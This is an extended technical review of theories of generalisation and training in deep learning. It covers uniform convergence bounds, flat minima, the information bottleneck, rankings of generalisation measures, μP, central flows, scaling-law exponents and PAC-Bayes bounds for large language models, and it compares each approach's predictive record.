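Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether bounds based on uniform convergence shrink as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 neurons wide, on different numbers of MNIST images, n. SGD used one image per step and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error therefore fell by about 63%, while the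 bounds grew by a factor of at least about 4.8. The bounds grew because the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms rose in proportion to n. Older bounds based on the number of parameters do shrink, as 1/√n, so theorists had introduced the problem while trying to improve on them.

The bounds predicted the wrong trend, so the usual defences of loose bounds fail here. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) report in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that people usually defend loose bounds by saying that the constants are not the best possible, or that a bound is meant to identify qualitative trends. A better defence is that the bounds improved with larger batches, so the failure depends partly on how people train networks.

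Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which no description of the functions SGD finds is precise enough to repair the bounds. The two classes have labels y = 1 and y = −1. Each input has a short part, 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a long part of random noise whose squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each of the n training examples. Its weights on the short part become 2nu, and its weights on the long part become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

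On a new example, the short part contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output. If the noise has 1,000 times as many dimensions as there are training examples, the long part typically contributes about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is almost always right. Reversing the noise in a training example leaves the short part's contribution at 4y but makes the long part's about −32y, so the classifier gets nearly every such example wrong.

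The reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original one, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of unlucky data sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every function. It therefore can't exclude each function's own bad data set, and has to allow for a generalisation gap of nearly 100%. This holds even if the class contains only the functions that gradient descent returns, all of which generalise almost perfectly.

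A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way. It learned to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.1, and its test error fell as n^(−0.5). When Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point onto the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points, which spoil the bound without affecting predictions on typical new data.

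The proof doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation, hypothetical one-sided bounds, or other methods such as algorithmic stability. It does cover PAC-Bayes bounds, which are also nearly vacuous in these examples. This is consistent with the useful bounds that Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated for MNIST, since a method can fail on a constructed task and work on a real one. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis that follows up this work, considers the milder explanation that networks have unusually large margins only around their training data. It reports no strong evidence for this and instead attributes the problem to uniform convergence itself. The MNIST experiments showed that particular bounds don't explain how error falls with more data. The stronger claim, that uniform convergence cannot explain ordinary deep learning, is still a conjecture.

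### Flat minima and the rescaling problem

Another popular explanation concerns the shape of the loss around a trained network. If the loss stays low over a wide region, the minimum is flat, and the learner can describe its weights with fewer digits. By the principle that shorter descriptions generalise better, flat minima should have lower test error than sharp ones. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made this argument in 1997. In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that SGD with small batches found flatter minima and generalised better. They measured sharpness as

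100 × (highest loss in a small box around w − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

where w is the trained weights.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most definitions of flatness can give different values for networks that compute the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For example, consider the network w₂ · max(0, w₁x) with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, and both fit the example perfectly. The curvature in the steepest direction is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. Increasing α further can make the curvature arbitrarily large.

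Measuring flatness by the size of the whole low-loss region doesn't help, because in this example the region extends indefinitely along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 and has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that the region around every such minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat by this measure. They traced the problem to the original argument for flatness, which relies on an information-theoretic quantity that doesn't depend on how the parameters are written, although flatness does.

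Defenders of flatness accepted the algebra but disputed its relevance. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such cases pathological and argues that sharpness tracks test error closely in the networks that training produces. It also cites training methods that seek flat regions and improve accuracy on various tasks. Others changed the definition of sharpness. If the curvature in each layer is multiplied by the squared size of that layer's weights, the two points in the example are equally sharp. However, rescaling single neurons instead of whole layers can still change these measures.

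An Oxford group that included Valle Pérez and Louis then tested whether flatter networks generalise better (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021, *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*). They used two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 500 and 5,000 training images. To get networks that fit the training data but differ in test accuracy, they added varying numbers of wrongly labelled images to the training set. With plain SGD, flatter networks did generalise better, though the points were widely scattered. When they trained a small fully connected network with Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly seeks flat regions, the correlation broke down. It weakened less when they trained a 50-layer residual network with Adam.

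The group also followed sharpness through a single run on MNIST. The network fitted all its training images at epoch 140, and sharpness kept falling after that, although the network's answers no longer changed. At epoch 639 they rescaled the weights with α = 5.9. Sharpness rose steeply, as Dinh and colleagues would expect, then dropped back quickly as training continued. This supports the defenders' view that SGD doesn't normally reach the rescaled solutions. The breakdown with Adam is more damaging, because Adam is an ordinary training method and nobody had rescaled the weights.

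The group proposed replacing flatness with the logarithm of the learned function's prior probability, log P(f). Rescaling can't change this quantity, because it depends on the function and not on a particular setting of the weights. It correlated closely with test accuracy for all the optimisers. On this view, flatness is an unreliable local indicator of the total volume of weight space that produces a function. The comparison may favour log P(f), though, because adding wrong labels makes the learned functions more complicated, and a theory based on simplicity should do well there. A good correlation across such networks doesn't imply that log P(f) can rank networks trained on clean labels.

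Recent tests have also moved from curvature to volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measures the volumes of minima and includes code to repeat the measurement on MNIST. The 2026 experiments by Pakman and colleagues also examine volume, without using flatness.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby proposed that a good network layer keeps the information about its input that helps to predict the label and discards the rest. The theory measures both with mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For an input X, a label Y and a layer's activity T, the best layer minimises

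I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

where β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information each layer held about the input and about the label during training. Their network had twelve binary inputs, which allow 4,096 input patterns, and narrow hidden layers of tanh units. To calculate the information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The layers gained information about the label early in training, then lost information about the input during a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the random motion of SGD once the error is small, and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. They expected the pattern to be even sharper in larger networks.

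Saxe, Dapello, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first reproduced the compression phase with the original code. When they replaced the tanh units with ReLU units, the compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. The team found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different method to estimate information.

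A single neuron is enough to explain why tanh networks seem to compress their inputs during training. Its output is tanh(wx), where x is drawn from a standard normal distribution. When w is about 0.9, the outputs spread almost evenly over the 30 bins and carry nearly log₂ 30, or 4.9, bits about x. As w grows further, more outputs fall into the two end bins near −1 and 1, until they carry little more than the sign of x, which is one bit. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information tends to fall. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive outputs spread over more bins as w grows.

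Saxe and colleagues also tested the other two claims. Full-batch gradient descent produced comparable compression, so compression doesn't require the noise of SGD. Deep linear networks could generalise without compressing, and some networks compressed without generalising well. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about them, but this happened while the networks were fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

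The dispute is partly about what the bins mean. A network without noise keeps infinitely many bits of information about a continuous input, and the figure becomes finite only when the researcher groups the outputs into bins or adds noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that noise is essential because without it mutual information can't distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one. Saxe and colleagues accept that binning can measure how complex a representation is, but they object that the networks contain no such noise and that networks computing the same function can get different values. The dependence on noise also weakens their own result a little, since a different choice of noise might reveal some compression in ReLU networks. But a quantity that can change while the function stays the same can't by itself explain how well the function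 generalises.

Tishby's side kept the two-phase account. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprints a 2018 version of the paper that still describes fast fitting followed by slow compression. The evidence since then has mostly favoured the critics. According to *The learning phases in NN* (2022), Bernhard Geiger concluded in a review that compression is more likely to be absent, and another group saw it consistently only in the output layer. The remaining claim applies only to certain networks and certain ways of measuring information, so it falls far short of a general explanation of why networks don't overfit.

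### Ranking forty measures at once

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures proposed to predict generalisation, using over 10,000 convolutional networks. The main set of 2,187 networks covered every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). The team trained these networks on CIFAR-10 until the training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the remaining loss could have predicted the generalisation gap. Repeated runs and tests on a second data set, SVHN (images of house numbers), gave similar results.

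The team scored each measure with Kendall's τ. A pair of networks agrees with the measure if the network with the higher value also has the larger gap. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs agree. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gaps with random errors of about two percentage points added gave a τ of 0.714.

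A high τ can be misleading, as an invented example with six networks shows.

| Learning rate | Dropout | Measure | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Off | 1 | 10% |
| High | On | 2 | 8% |
| Medium | Off | 3 | 20% |
| Medium | On | 4 | 18% |
| Low | Off | 5 | 30% |
| Low | On | 6 | 28% |

Of the 15 pairs, 12 have different learning rates, and in all of these the network with the higher measure has the larger generalisation gap. The other three pairs differ only in dropout, and in these the network with the higher measure always has the smaller gap. So τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6, which seems high even though using the measure to choose dropout would give the wrong answer every time. The learning rate may affect both the measure and the gap, with no direct connection between the two.

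Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ among networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, and averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters to get a score they call Ψ. In the invented example, τ is 1 for learning rate and −1 for dropout, so Ψ is 0. The table below gives some of the real results. A positive number means networks with higher values of a measure tended to have larger gaps, as the theory behind each measure predicts.

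| Measure | Dropout varies | Learning rate varies | Depth varies | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.909 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.762 | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.270 | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness | −0.359 | 0.716 | 0.816 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.484 | 0.516 |

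The spectral-norm bound belongs to the family that Nagarajan and Kolter tested, and here it ranked networks backwards whichever hyperparameter changed. Sharpness did much better overall, but it also ranked networks backwards when only dropout changed, like the measure in the invented example. The best measure in the table perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, which also removes much of the rescaling problem.

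### What averages hid

Ψ is still an average, so a measure that is always right about six hyperparameters and always wrong about the seventh would score 5/7, or about 0.71. Dziugaite and colleagues argued that a theory should be judged by its worst case, and they repeated the comparison on that basis with 24 measures and about 1.6 million pairs of training runs. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of two layers or three. For each pair, they trained ten networks with each setting and counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change.

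Each of the 24 measures made the wrong prediction every time for at least one pair of settings. Most correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but some norm-based measures failed to do so for shallow, narrow networks, much as Nagarajan and Kolter had found in an experiment designed for the purpose. Most measures failed to predict the effect of changing depth in most settings, though a few PAC-Bayes measures did better.

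Changing the width of an overparameterised network barely changes its test error, so which of two networks looks better is often due to noise. After Dziugaite and colleagues discarded differences no larger than the noise, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width remained. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such differences, so some of their scores for width may reflect noise.

Judging a measure by its worst case is severe, because a measure that fails in one setting out of hundreds gets the same score as a useless one, and no useful theory covers every setting. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge this and also report how each measure does in the best 90% of settings. A list of the places where a theory fails is more useful. For example, one PAC-Bayes measure's failures to predict the effect of depth were almost all on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. The two studies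 also disagree in places. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none much better than a coin flip. This may be because most of the first team's networks used dropout and none of the second team's did. Jiang, Neyshabur and Mobahi were later among the organisers of a public contest to find better predictors, the *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020).

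### How much can such tests settle?

A measure could pass all these tests and still explain nothing. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of the support vector machine, an older method that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. One valid bound on its error depends on the length of its weight vector. Multiplying all the weights by ten after training makes this bound ten times as large but leaves every prediction unchanged. The length reflects how hard the data were to separate and doesn't cause good or bad predictions. Test error on held-out examples is a more extreme case, since it predicts performance better than any theory does but doesn't explain why the network performs that way.

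Changing a property such as flatness during training is more informative than correlating it with test error. If flatness helps, training methods designed to find flat minima should reduce test error, and some do. But these methods may also change other things, so flatness may not be the cause of the improvement. A negative result is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that adding a penalty on a measure can make training harder, or that SGD may already keep the measure low without one.

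Failed predictions also leave room for argument, because every test relies on assumptions besides the theory itself (the Duhem–Quine problem). Defenders of the information bottleneck can blame the binning used to estimate mutual information, defenders of flatness can blame the definition of sharpness, defenders of norm-based bounds can blame the batch size, and Bayesians can blame the infinite-width approximation. Such a reply is more convincing if the corrected theory also succeeds in cases it was not corrected to fit. Scaling the perturbations used to measure sharpness to the size of the weights did well by this standard. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, it matched or improved the score of ordinary sharpness for all seven hyperparameters, including several with no obvious connection to rescaling. However, the team tried many variants on the same networks, so the gain needs confirming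 on new ones.

It is also unclear how far these results extend. The networks in these experiments classified digits, small photographs, house numbers or artificial patterns, and in the two large comparisons they fitted their training data almost perfectly. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times and never fit it exactly, so a measure that ranks networks with zero training error may not apply to them. The 2026 tests of the volume hypothesis don't resolve this, since they also used small image classifiers. The negative results carry over better than the positive ones, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all networks, whereas researchers would have to test a measure that works on CIFAR-10 again on language models before relying on it there.

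## What each approach has predicted successfully

A few theories have made correct predictions, but their successes are hard to compare. A theory that gives the right learning rate (step size) for a large network is useful even if it doesn't predict test error, while a valid bound on test error may be too loose to use. To compare theories, we can ask the same questions about each. Did it give a number, and did theorists calculate it before anyone measured it? Does it apply to new data or only to training? Does it hold for large models, and does anyone use it?

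### Learning curves from the neural tangent kernel

Theorists can calculate test error most completely in the lazy limit, where training barely changes the weights. They replace the network by a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is linear regression with one feature for each parameter. A training step on input x also changes the output on another input x′, in proportion to the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

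K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that training such a network on squared error with very small steps amounts to kernel regression, an older method that theorists understand well.

The kernel and the distribution of inputs determine a list of patterns, each with a strength λᵢ (mathematicians call them eigenfunctions and eigenvalues). A network that fits n noise-free examples exactly learns roughly the fraction ℓᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of pattern i, where the constant κ makes all the fractions add up to n. If vᵢ² is the part of the target's variance that lies in pattern i, the mean squared error on new data is approximately

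n / (n − Σ ℓᵢ²) × Σ (1 − ℓᵢ)² vᵢ²

Suppose there are ten patterns of strength 1 and a thousand of strength 0.01. With 109 examples, κ is about 0.09, so the network learns 92% of each strong pattern and 10% of each weak one. Its expected error is 0.8% of the target's variance if the target consists of strong patterns, and 97% if it consists of weak ones.

Repeating the calculation for different values of n gives a learning curve, with no constants fitted to the test results. Simon and colleagues say these curves accurately predict the test error of networks in this regime. The calculation requires the target's vᵢ², which for photographs must be estimated from labelled examples. The theory can therefore explain why a given architecture learns one task more easily than another, but it can't predict the error on a task with no labelled examples.

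Because the patterns and their strengths are fixed before training, the theory leaves out feature learning and doesn't cover most training of large models. Fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished language model a little further on a particular task, may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the straight-line approximation nearly holds there. Researchers also use the kernel to estimate which training examples influenced a model's output.

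### Reusing a learning rate on a larger network

The maximal update parameterisation (μP) is a set of rules for changing the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote each setting in the form

η = η₀ · widthᶜ

and looked for exponents c that keep training stable at infinite width. They found that every choice that neither blows up nor leaves the network unable to learn leads to either the lazy limit or the rich one, in which networks learn features. μP is the choice of exponents that leads to the rich limit.

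A rough argument gives the exponent for a hidden layer. Each neuron sums N incoming signals, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random and typically about 1/√N in size, so the contributions largely cancel and the sum is around 1. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, changes every weight by about the learning rate η at each step. These changes are coordinated, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the neuron's input changes by about ηN. To keep this change the same size in a wider network, η must shrink as 1/N. A rate of 0.0032 for a layer 256 neurons wide becomes 0.0001 for a layer 8,192 wide. Layers that receive the input or produce the output need different exponents.

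Yang's team tested the rules on transformers of different widths trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider with the usual settings, but the best value of η₀ hardly changed with μP. Engineers can therefore tune η₀ on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and reuse the value on a wide one. Simon and colleagues report that this works for production-size models.

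μP is quantitative, derived from theory, effective at scale and used in practice, but it predicts how to train a network rather than how well the network will do on new data. The theory also only partly explains why μP works. It describes infinitely wide networks, but doesn't explain why the best training settings already stabilise in real networks, whose widths are far smaller than the number of training examples. Work from 2024 and 2025 suggests that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

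### Predicting the path of a training run

Jeremy Cohen discovered that sharpness hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, in a regime called the edge of stability. This discovery has since led to a theory of the path the weights take during training. Each swing of the weights is hard to predict in this regime, so *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) calculates only their average path.

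They wrote the weights as w̄ + xu, where w̄ is the average position and x is the size of the current swing in the direction u of greatest curvature. If S is the sharpness, the gradient at that point is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The middle term pushes the weights back and forth and averages to zero. The last term doesn't average out, because x² is positive on both sides of the swing, and its effect is to push the weights towards lower sharpness. Replacing x² with its average σ² gives the central flow:

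dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The sharpness must stay at 2/η, and only one value of σ² keeps it there:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures how fast the sharpness would rise if the weights moved downhill on the loss. If ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ is 3 and ‖∇S‖² is 600, then σ² is 0.01 and a typical swing has size 0.1.

In one test, the team trained a vision transformer (a transformer that reads images) on part of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01. After the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900, the path with infinitely small steps, theorists' usual approximation, drifted away from the real weights. The central flow stayed close to them, and the calculated σ² matched the measured size of the swings. The team also derived versions of the central flow for several unstable directions at once and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

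Few theories of deep learning have predicted so much about an ordinary network in such detail. However, the derivation starts from the measured plateau in sharpness and covers only training on the full data set at every step. Calculating the path also requires the gradients of both the loss and the sharpness, so it doesn't avoid the computation needed for training. The theory describes only training and doesn't explain generalisation. Simon and colleagues list the question of why lower curvature sometimes improves generalisation as an open problem, and the earlier experiments with Adam give reason to doubt that it always does.

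### Scaling laws as extrapolation

Scaling laws do concern performance on new data. For the amount of training data D, a typical law is

L = L₀ + c/D^α

where L₀ is the loss that no amount of data can remove. Researchers found such laws by plotting measurements and fitting c, α and L₀.

Engineers have tested these laws by extrapolating to models that nobody had yet trained. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded from their fits that developers were training language models on too little text, and that doubling a model's size should mean doubling its data. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), they checked this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training it took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed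 both Gopher and a model with 530 billion parameters.

This was a quantitative prediction about a large model, made before training, and it changed how companies build language models. It relied on a regularity that researchers had measured but not explained, so nobody can say when it might stop holding. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents aren't necessarily universal. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, rigorous theory covers shallow networks that learn features but not transformers, the networks in which researchers first documented these laws.

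### Rival derivations of the exponents

In February 2026 a group of physicists proposed a way to calculate the data exponent α from the text itself. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that a network can use a word n places back only if it can detect that word's connection with the next one. In their measurements, the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). With P training tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√P. The useful context therefore reaches back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. A longer context also reduces the uncertainty about the next token, which approaches its limit as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

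L − L₀ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore reduce the removable part of the loss by about 35% for the stories and 28% for the articles. The team trained small transformers from scratch on both collections, and the measured losses fell at rates consistent with these predictions. The losses for different context lengths also collapsed onto a single curve when the team rescaled them as the theory requires.

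The formula has no constants fitted to the learning curves, but it isn't wholly independent of trained networks, because the team estimated γ from the losses of the models trained on the most text. In response, they show that several architectures and a method based on counting phrases give consistent values of γ. The narrow range of the test is a more serious limit, because the useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens long, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, which the team expects to be false for shallow networks and kernel methods.

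Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data. They propose

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, m is the network's width and ℓ is its depth. They attribute the power of one third to the softmax, the function that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, the gradients shrink in a way that doesn't depend on the details of the text. The width term comes from features that interfere because the network has more of them than dimensions, and the depth term from layers that average out one another's errors. Large models see most of their text only once, so the amount of data grows roughly in step with τ and should have the same exponent.

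Liu and Gore checked the formula on Pythia, a family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they fitted the time exponent freely for four of the models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Their evidence for the data exponent is weaker. Hoffmann's team reported 0.28 for the Chinchilla experiments, and another group later reanalysed the results and got 0.37. Liu and Gore point out that both values are close to one third, but they differ too much for these experiments to determine the exponent precisely.

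With Liu and Gore's exponent of one third, ten times as much data removes 54% of the removable loss, compared with 28% or 35% under Cagnetta's formula. Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta's formula describes an early stage of training and theirs a later one. That may be right, but it would be more convincing if someone calculated in advance where the change should occur. Another test would be to train on texts with clearly different values of γ/(2β). The exponent should change if Cagnetta's theory is right, but only the coefficients should change if Liu and Gore's is. TinyStories and WikiText are too similar for this test, since their predicted exponents differ by only about 1.5 times the uncertainty of the difference.

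Other evidence is mixed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* reports that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the architecture, which favours Cagnetta and colleagues. Simon and colleagues doubt that the exponents are simple fractions. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives an exact law for a toy model that predicts each word from the previous one. In this law, the loss depends on the model's width and on how unequal the word frequencies are, and it closely matched experiments on real text. But the model's word representations are random and untrained, so the result can't establish what happens in a transformer.

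### Bounds that reached language models

Work that starts from priors has its longest record in generalisation bounds. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated a PAC-Bayes bound for a network with about 470,000 parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits in two classes. They added noise to the trained weights and adjusted the noise to make the bound as small as possible. The noisy network had a test error of 3.4%, against a bound of 16.1%. That gap would be poor for a prediction, but earlier bounds for such networks had usually been no better than guessing.

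Later bounds mostly rely on compression. If a program can describe a trained model in C bits, the theorist can give it the prior weight 2^(−C). When the loss varies over a range Δ, its expected value on new data is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

training loss + Δ · √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Sanae Lotfi and her colleagues applied this idea in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) to models the largest of which had over 800 million parameters. Because they counted each document as one example, n was small, and they had to train the models in a restricted way that made them easy to compress but left them writing poor text.

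Lotfi's follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counted tokens instead of documents and gave bounds for LLaMA models with up to 70 billion parameters on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. Counting tokens helps because the second term in the formula shrinks as the number of examples grows. If a model with 70 billion parameters needs two bits for each, that term is about 0.2Δ with 1.2 trillion tokens, but about 70Δ with ten million documents, which is too large to be useful. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the proof needs a different inequality. It guarantees only how well the model predicts fresh next tokens after the contexts in its training text, which is weaker than a guarantee for new documents.

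*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose size and data grow together, as Hoffmann's team recommended, so the number of parameters per token stays constant. Larger models also have less variable losses and lose less accuracy when their weights are stored with fewer bits. From these properties, Finzi and colleagues derived a scaling law for the generalisation gap, with bounds that tighten as models grow. Predicting this trend is more informative than giving a single loose limit, and the trend is the opposite of the one Nagarajan and Kolter found in norm-based bounds.

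All of these bounds are still loose. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound of 12 bits would count as non-vacuous, even though a good model's loss is only a few bits. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the best bounds for neural networks are much weaker than the estimate from a held-out test set, so someone who wants to know how well a model generalises will run the test instead. Lotfi's team also says its results disprove the claim that larger language models are simply better at regurgitating their training data. The results do show that these models don't only memorise, but a model can generalise and memorise at the same time.

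### What a valid bound implies about the prior

*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that a PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior that doesn't depend on the training data. The prior doesn't have to describe the world or the network. Two theorists who choose different priors before training can both calculate valid bounds, although at most one of the priors can match how often random weights compute each function. In the work on language models, the prior gives more weight to models that a chosen program can compress to a smaller size.

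A small bound therefore supports only part of the Bayesian case. It shows that training found a function with a short description, which fits Wilson's view that networks have a soft preference for simple functions. It doesn't show that this preference comes from the starting weights or that SGD samples from a posterior. A large bound wouldn't refute those two claims, because the true error could be far below it.

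The Bayesian claims about real networks need evidence from tests they could have failed, which bounds don't provide. The strongest such evidence so far comes from two studies. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used the prior of untrained Boolean networks to predict the complexity of the functions that SGD would find, and Rubin and colleagues calculated how weights are distributed in networks that learn features.

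### Results that both sides can claim

The theory of infinitely wide networks began with Neal's Bayesian work on untrained networks. Theorists at Google Brain later calculated, layer by layer, how similar the signals from two inputs remain as they pass through a deep random network. This calculation gives the covariance matrix K of the Bayesian prior, and engineers can also use it to choose how large to make the starting weights. Yang's Tensor Programs theorems extended the calculation to training and led to μP.

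A Bayesian can fairly claim the starting point, but μP came from studying gradient training in the rich limit, so its success doesn't confirm that SGD samples from a posterior. The learning curves of kernel theory belong to both approaches. Kernel regression gives the same prediction as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with the same kernel, so the error formula above applies to either. The researchers also overlap, since J. Zico Kolter, Nagarajan's co-author, worked on both the central flows and Finzi's bounds.

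### What changed Chan's mind

Lawrence Chan had missed much of this history when he wrote his sceptical review of learning mechanics. A few days later, after talking to colleagues and reading or rereading many of the papers, he published a follow-up, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He explained that his view of infinite-width theory had come mainly from Gaussian processes and the NTK, which he found beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn". He had known about μP but had attributed it to Yang's individual brilliance.

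Chan then discovered that Yang had built on the work at Google Brain. He guessed that he had overlooked that work because it shared the name "mean-field theory" with a separate theory of how two-layer networks learn features. He concluded that at least one research tradition had made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that were confirmed in practice. He now tells newcomers who like mathematics to start with mean-field theory and Tensor Programs, instead of singular learning theory, which he used to suggest half-heartedly.

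Chan still thought theorists were far from explaining why overparameterised networks trained with SGD generalise, why particular architectures work, or which features a network will learn. In his view, the new theories didn't address the problems that Zhang and colleagues and Nagarajan and Kolter had raised, and those results were still damning for the older work on PAC-Bayes and uniform convergence. When a commenter objected that μP only keeps signals at a stable size, Chan replied that it was the main, and perhaps the only, concrete application of the theory. He took it as evidence against the charge that theory had no successes, though he thought the lack of other applications supported that charge.

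His revised view fits the evidence on μP well, because μP's success is in training rather than generalisation. His verdict on PAC-Bayes is fair for the bounds available in 2016, but the later bounds, though inaccurate, do distinguish a network that has learned from one that has memorised random labels.

### The records compared

In the table, "use" means use outside research on theory. The learning coefficient entry covers the tests of singular learning theory in small models and the measurements of the coefficient in language models.

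| Result | Gives a number? | Before the measurement? | What it concerns | Large models? | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK learning curves | Yes | Yes, if the target is known | Test error | Perhaps for fine-tuning | Some, for tracing the influence of training data |
| μP | Yes | Yes | Training settings | Yes | Yes |
| Central flows | Yes | Path yes, sharpness plateau no | Training | Not yet | No |
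| Fitted scaling laws | Yes | Yes, by extrapolation | Test loss | Yes | Yes |
| Exponents from text statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | Yes | Partly, since γ comes from trained models | Test loss | Not yet | No |
| Fixed exponents (Liu and Gore) | Exponents yes, coefficients no | Mostly checked on existing models | Test loss | Fits models of up to 12 billion parameters | No |
| Prior of untrained Boolean networks | Yes | Yes, if the target is known | Complexity of the learned function | No | No |
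| Bayesian theories of feature learning | Yes | Yes | Mainly weights and outputs after long, noisy training | No | No |
| Learning coefficient | In small models | In small models | Which solution the posterior favours | Measured, not predicted | No |
| PAC-Bayes and compression bounds | Upper limit only | Yes, without test data | Test error or loss | Up to 70 billion parameters | Rarely |
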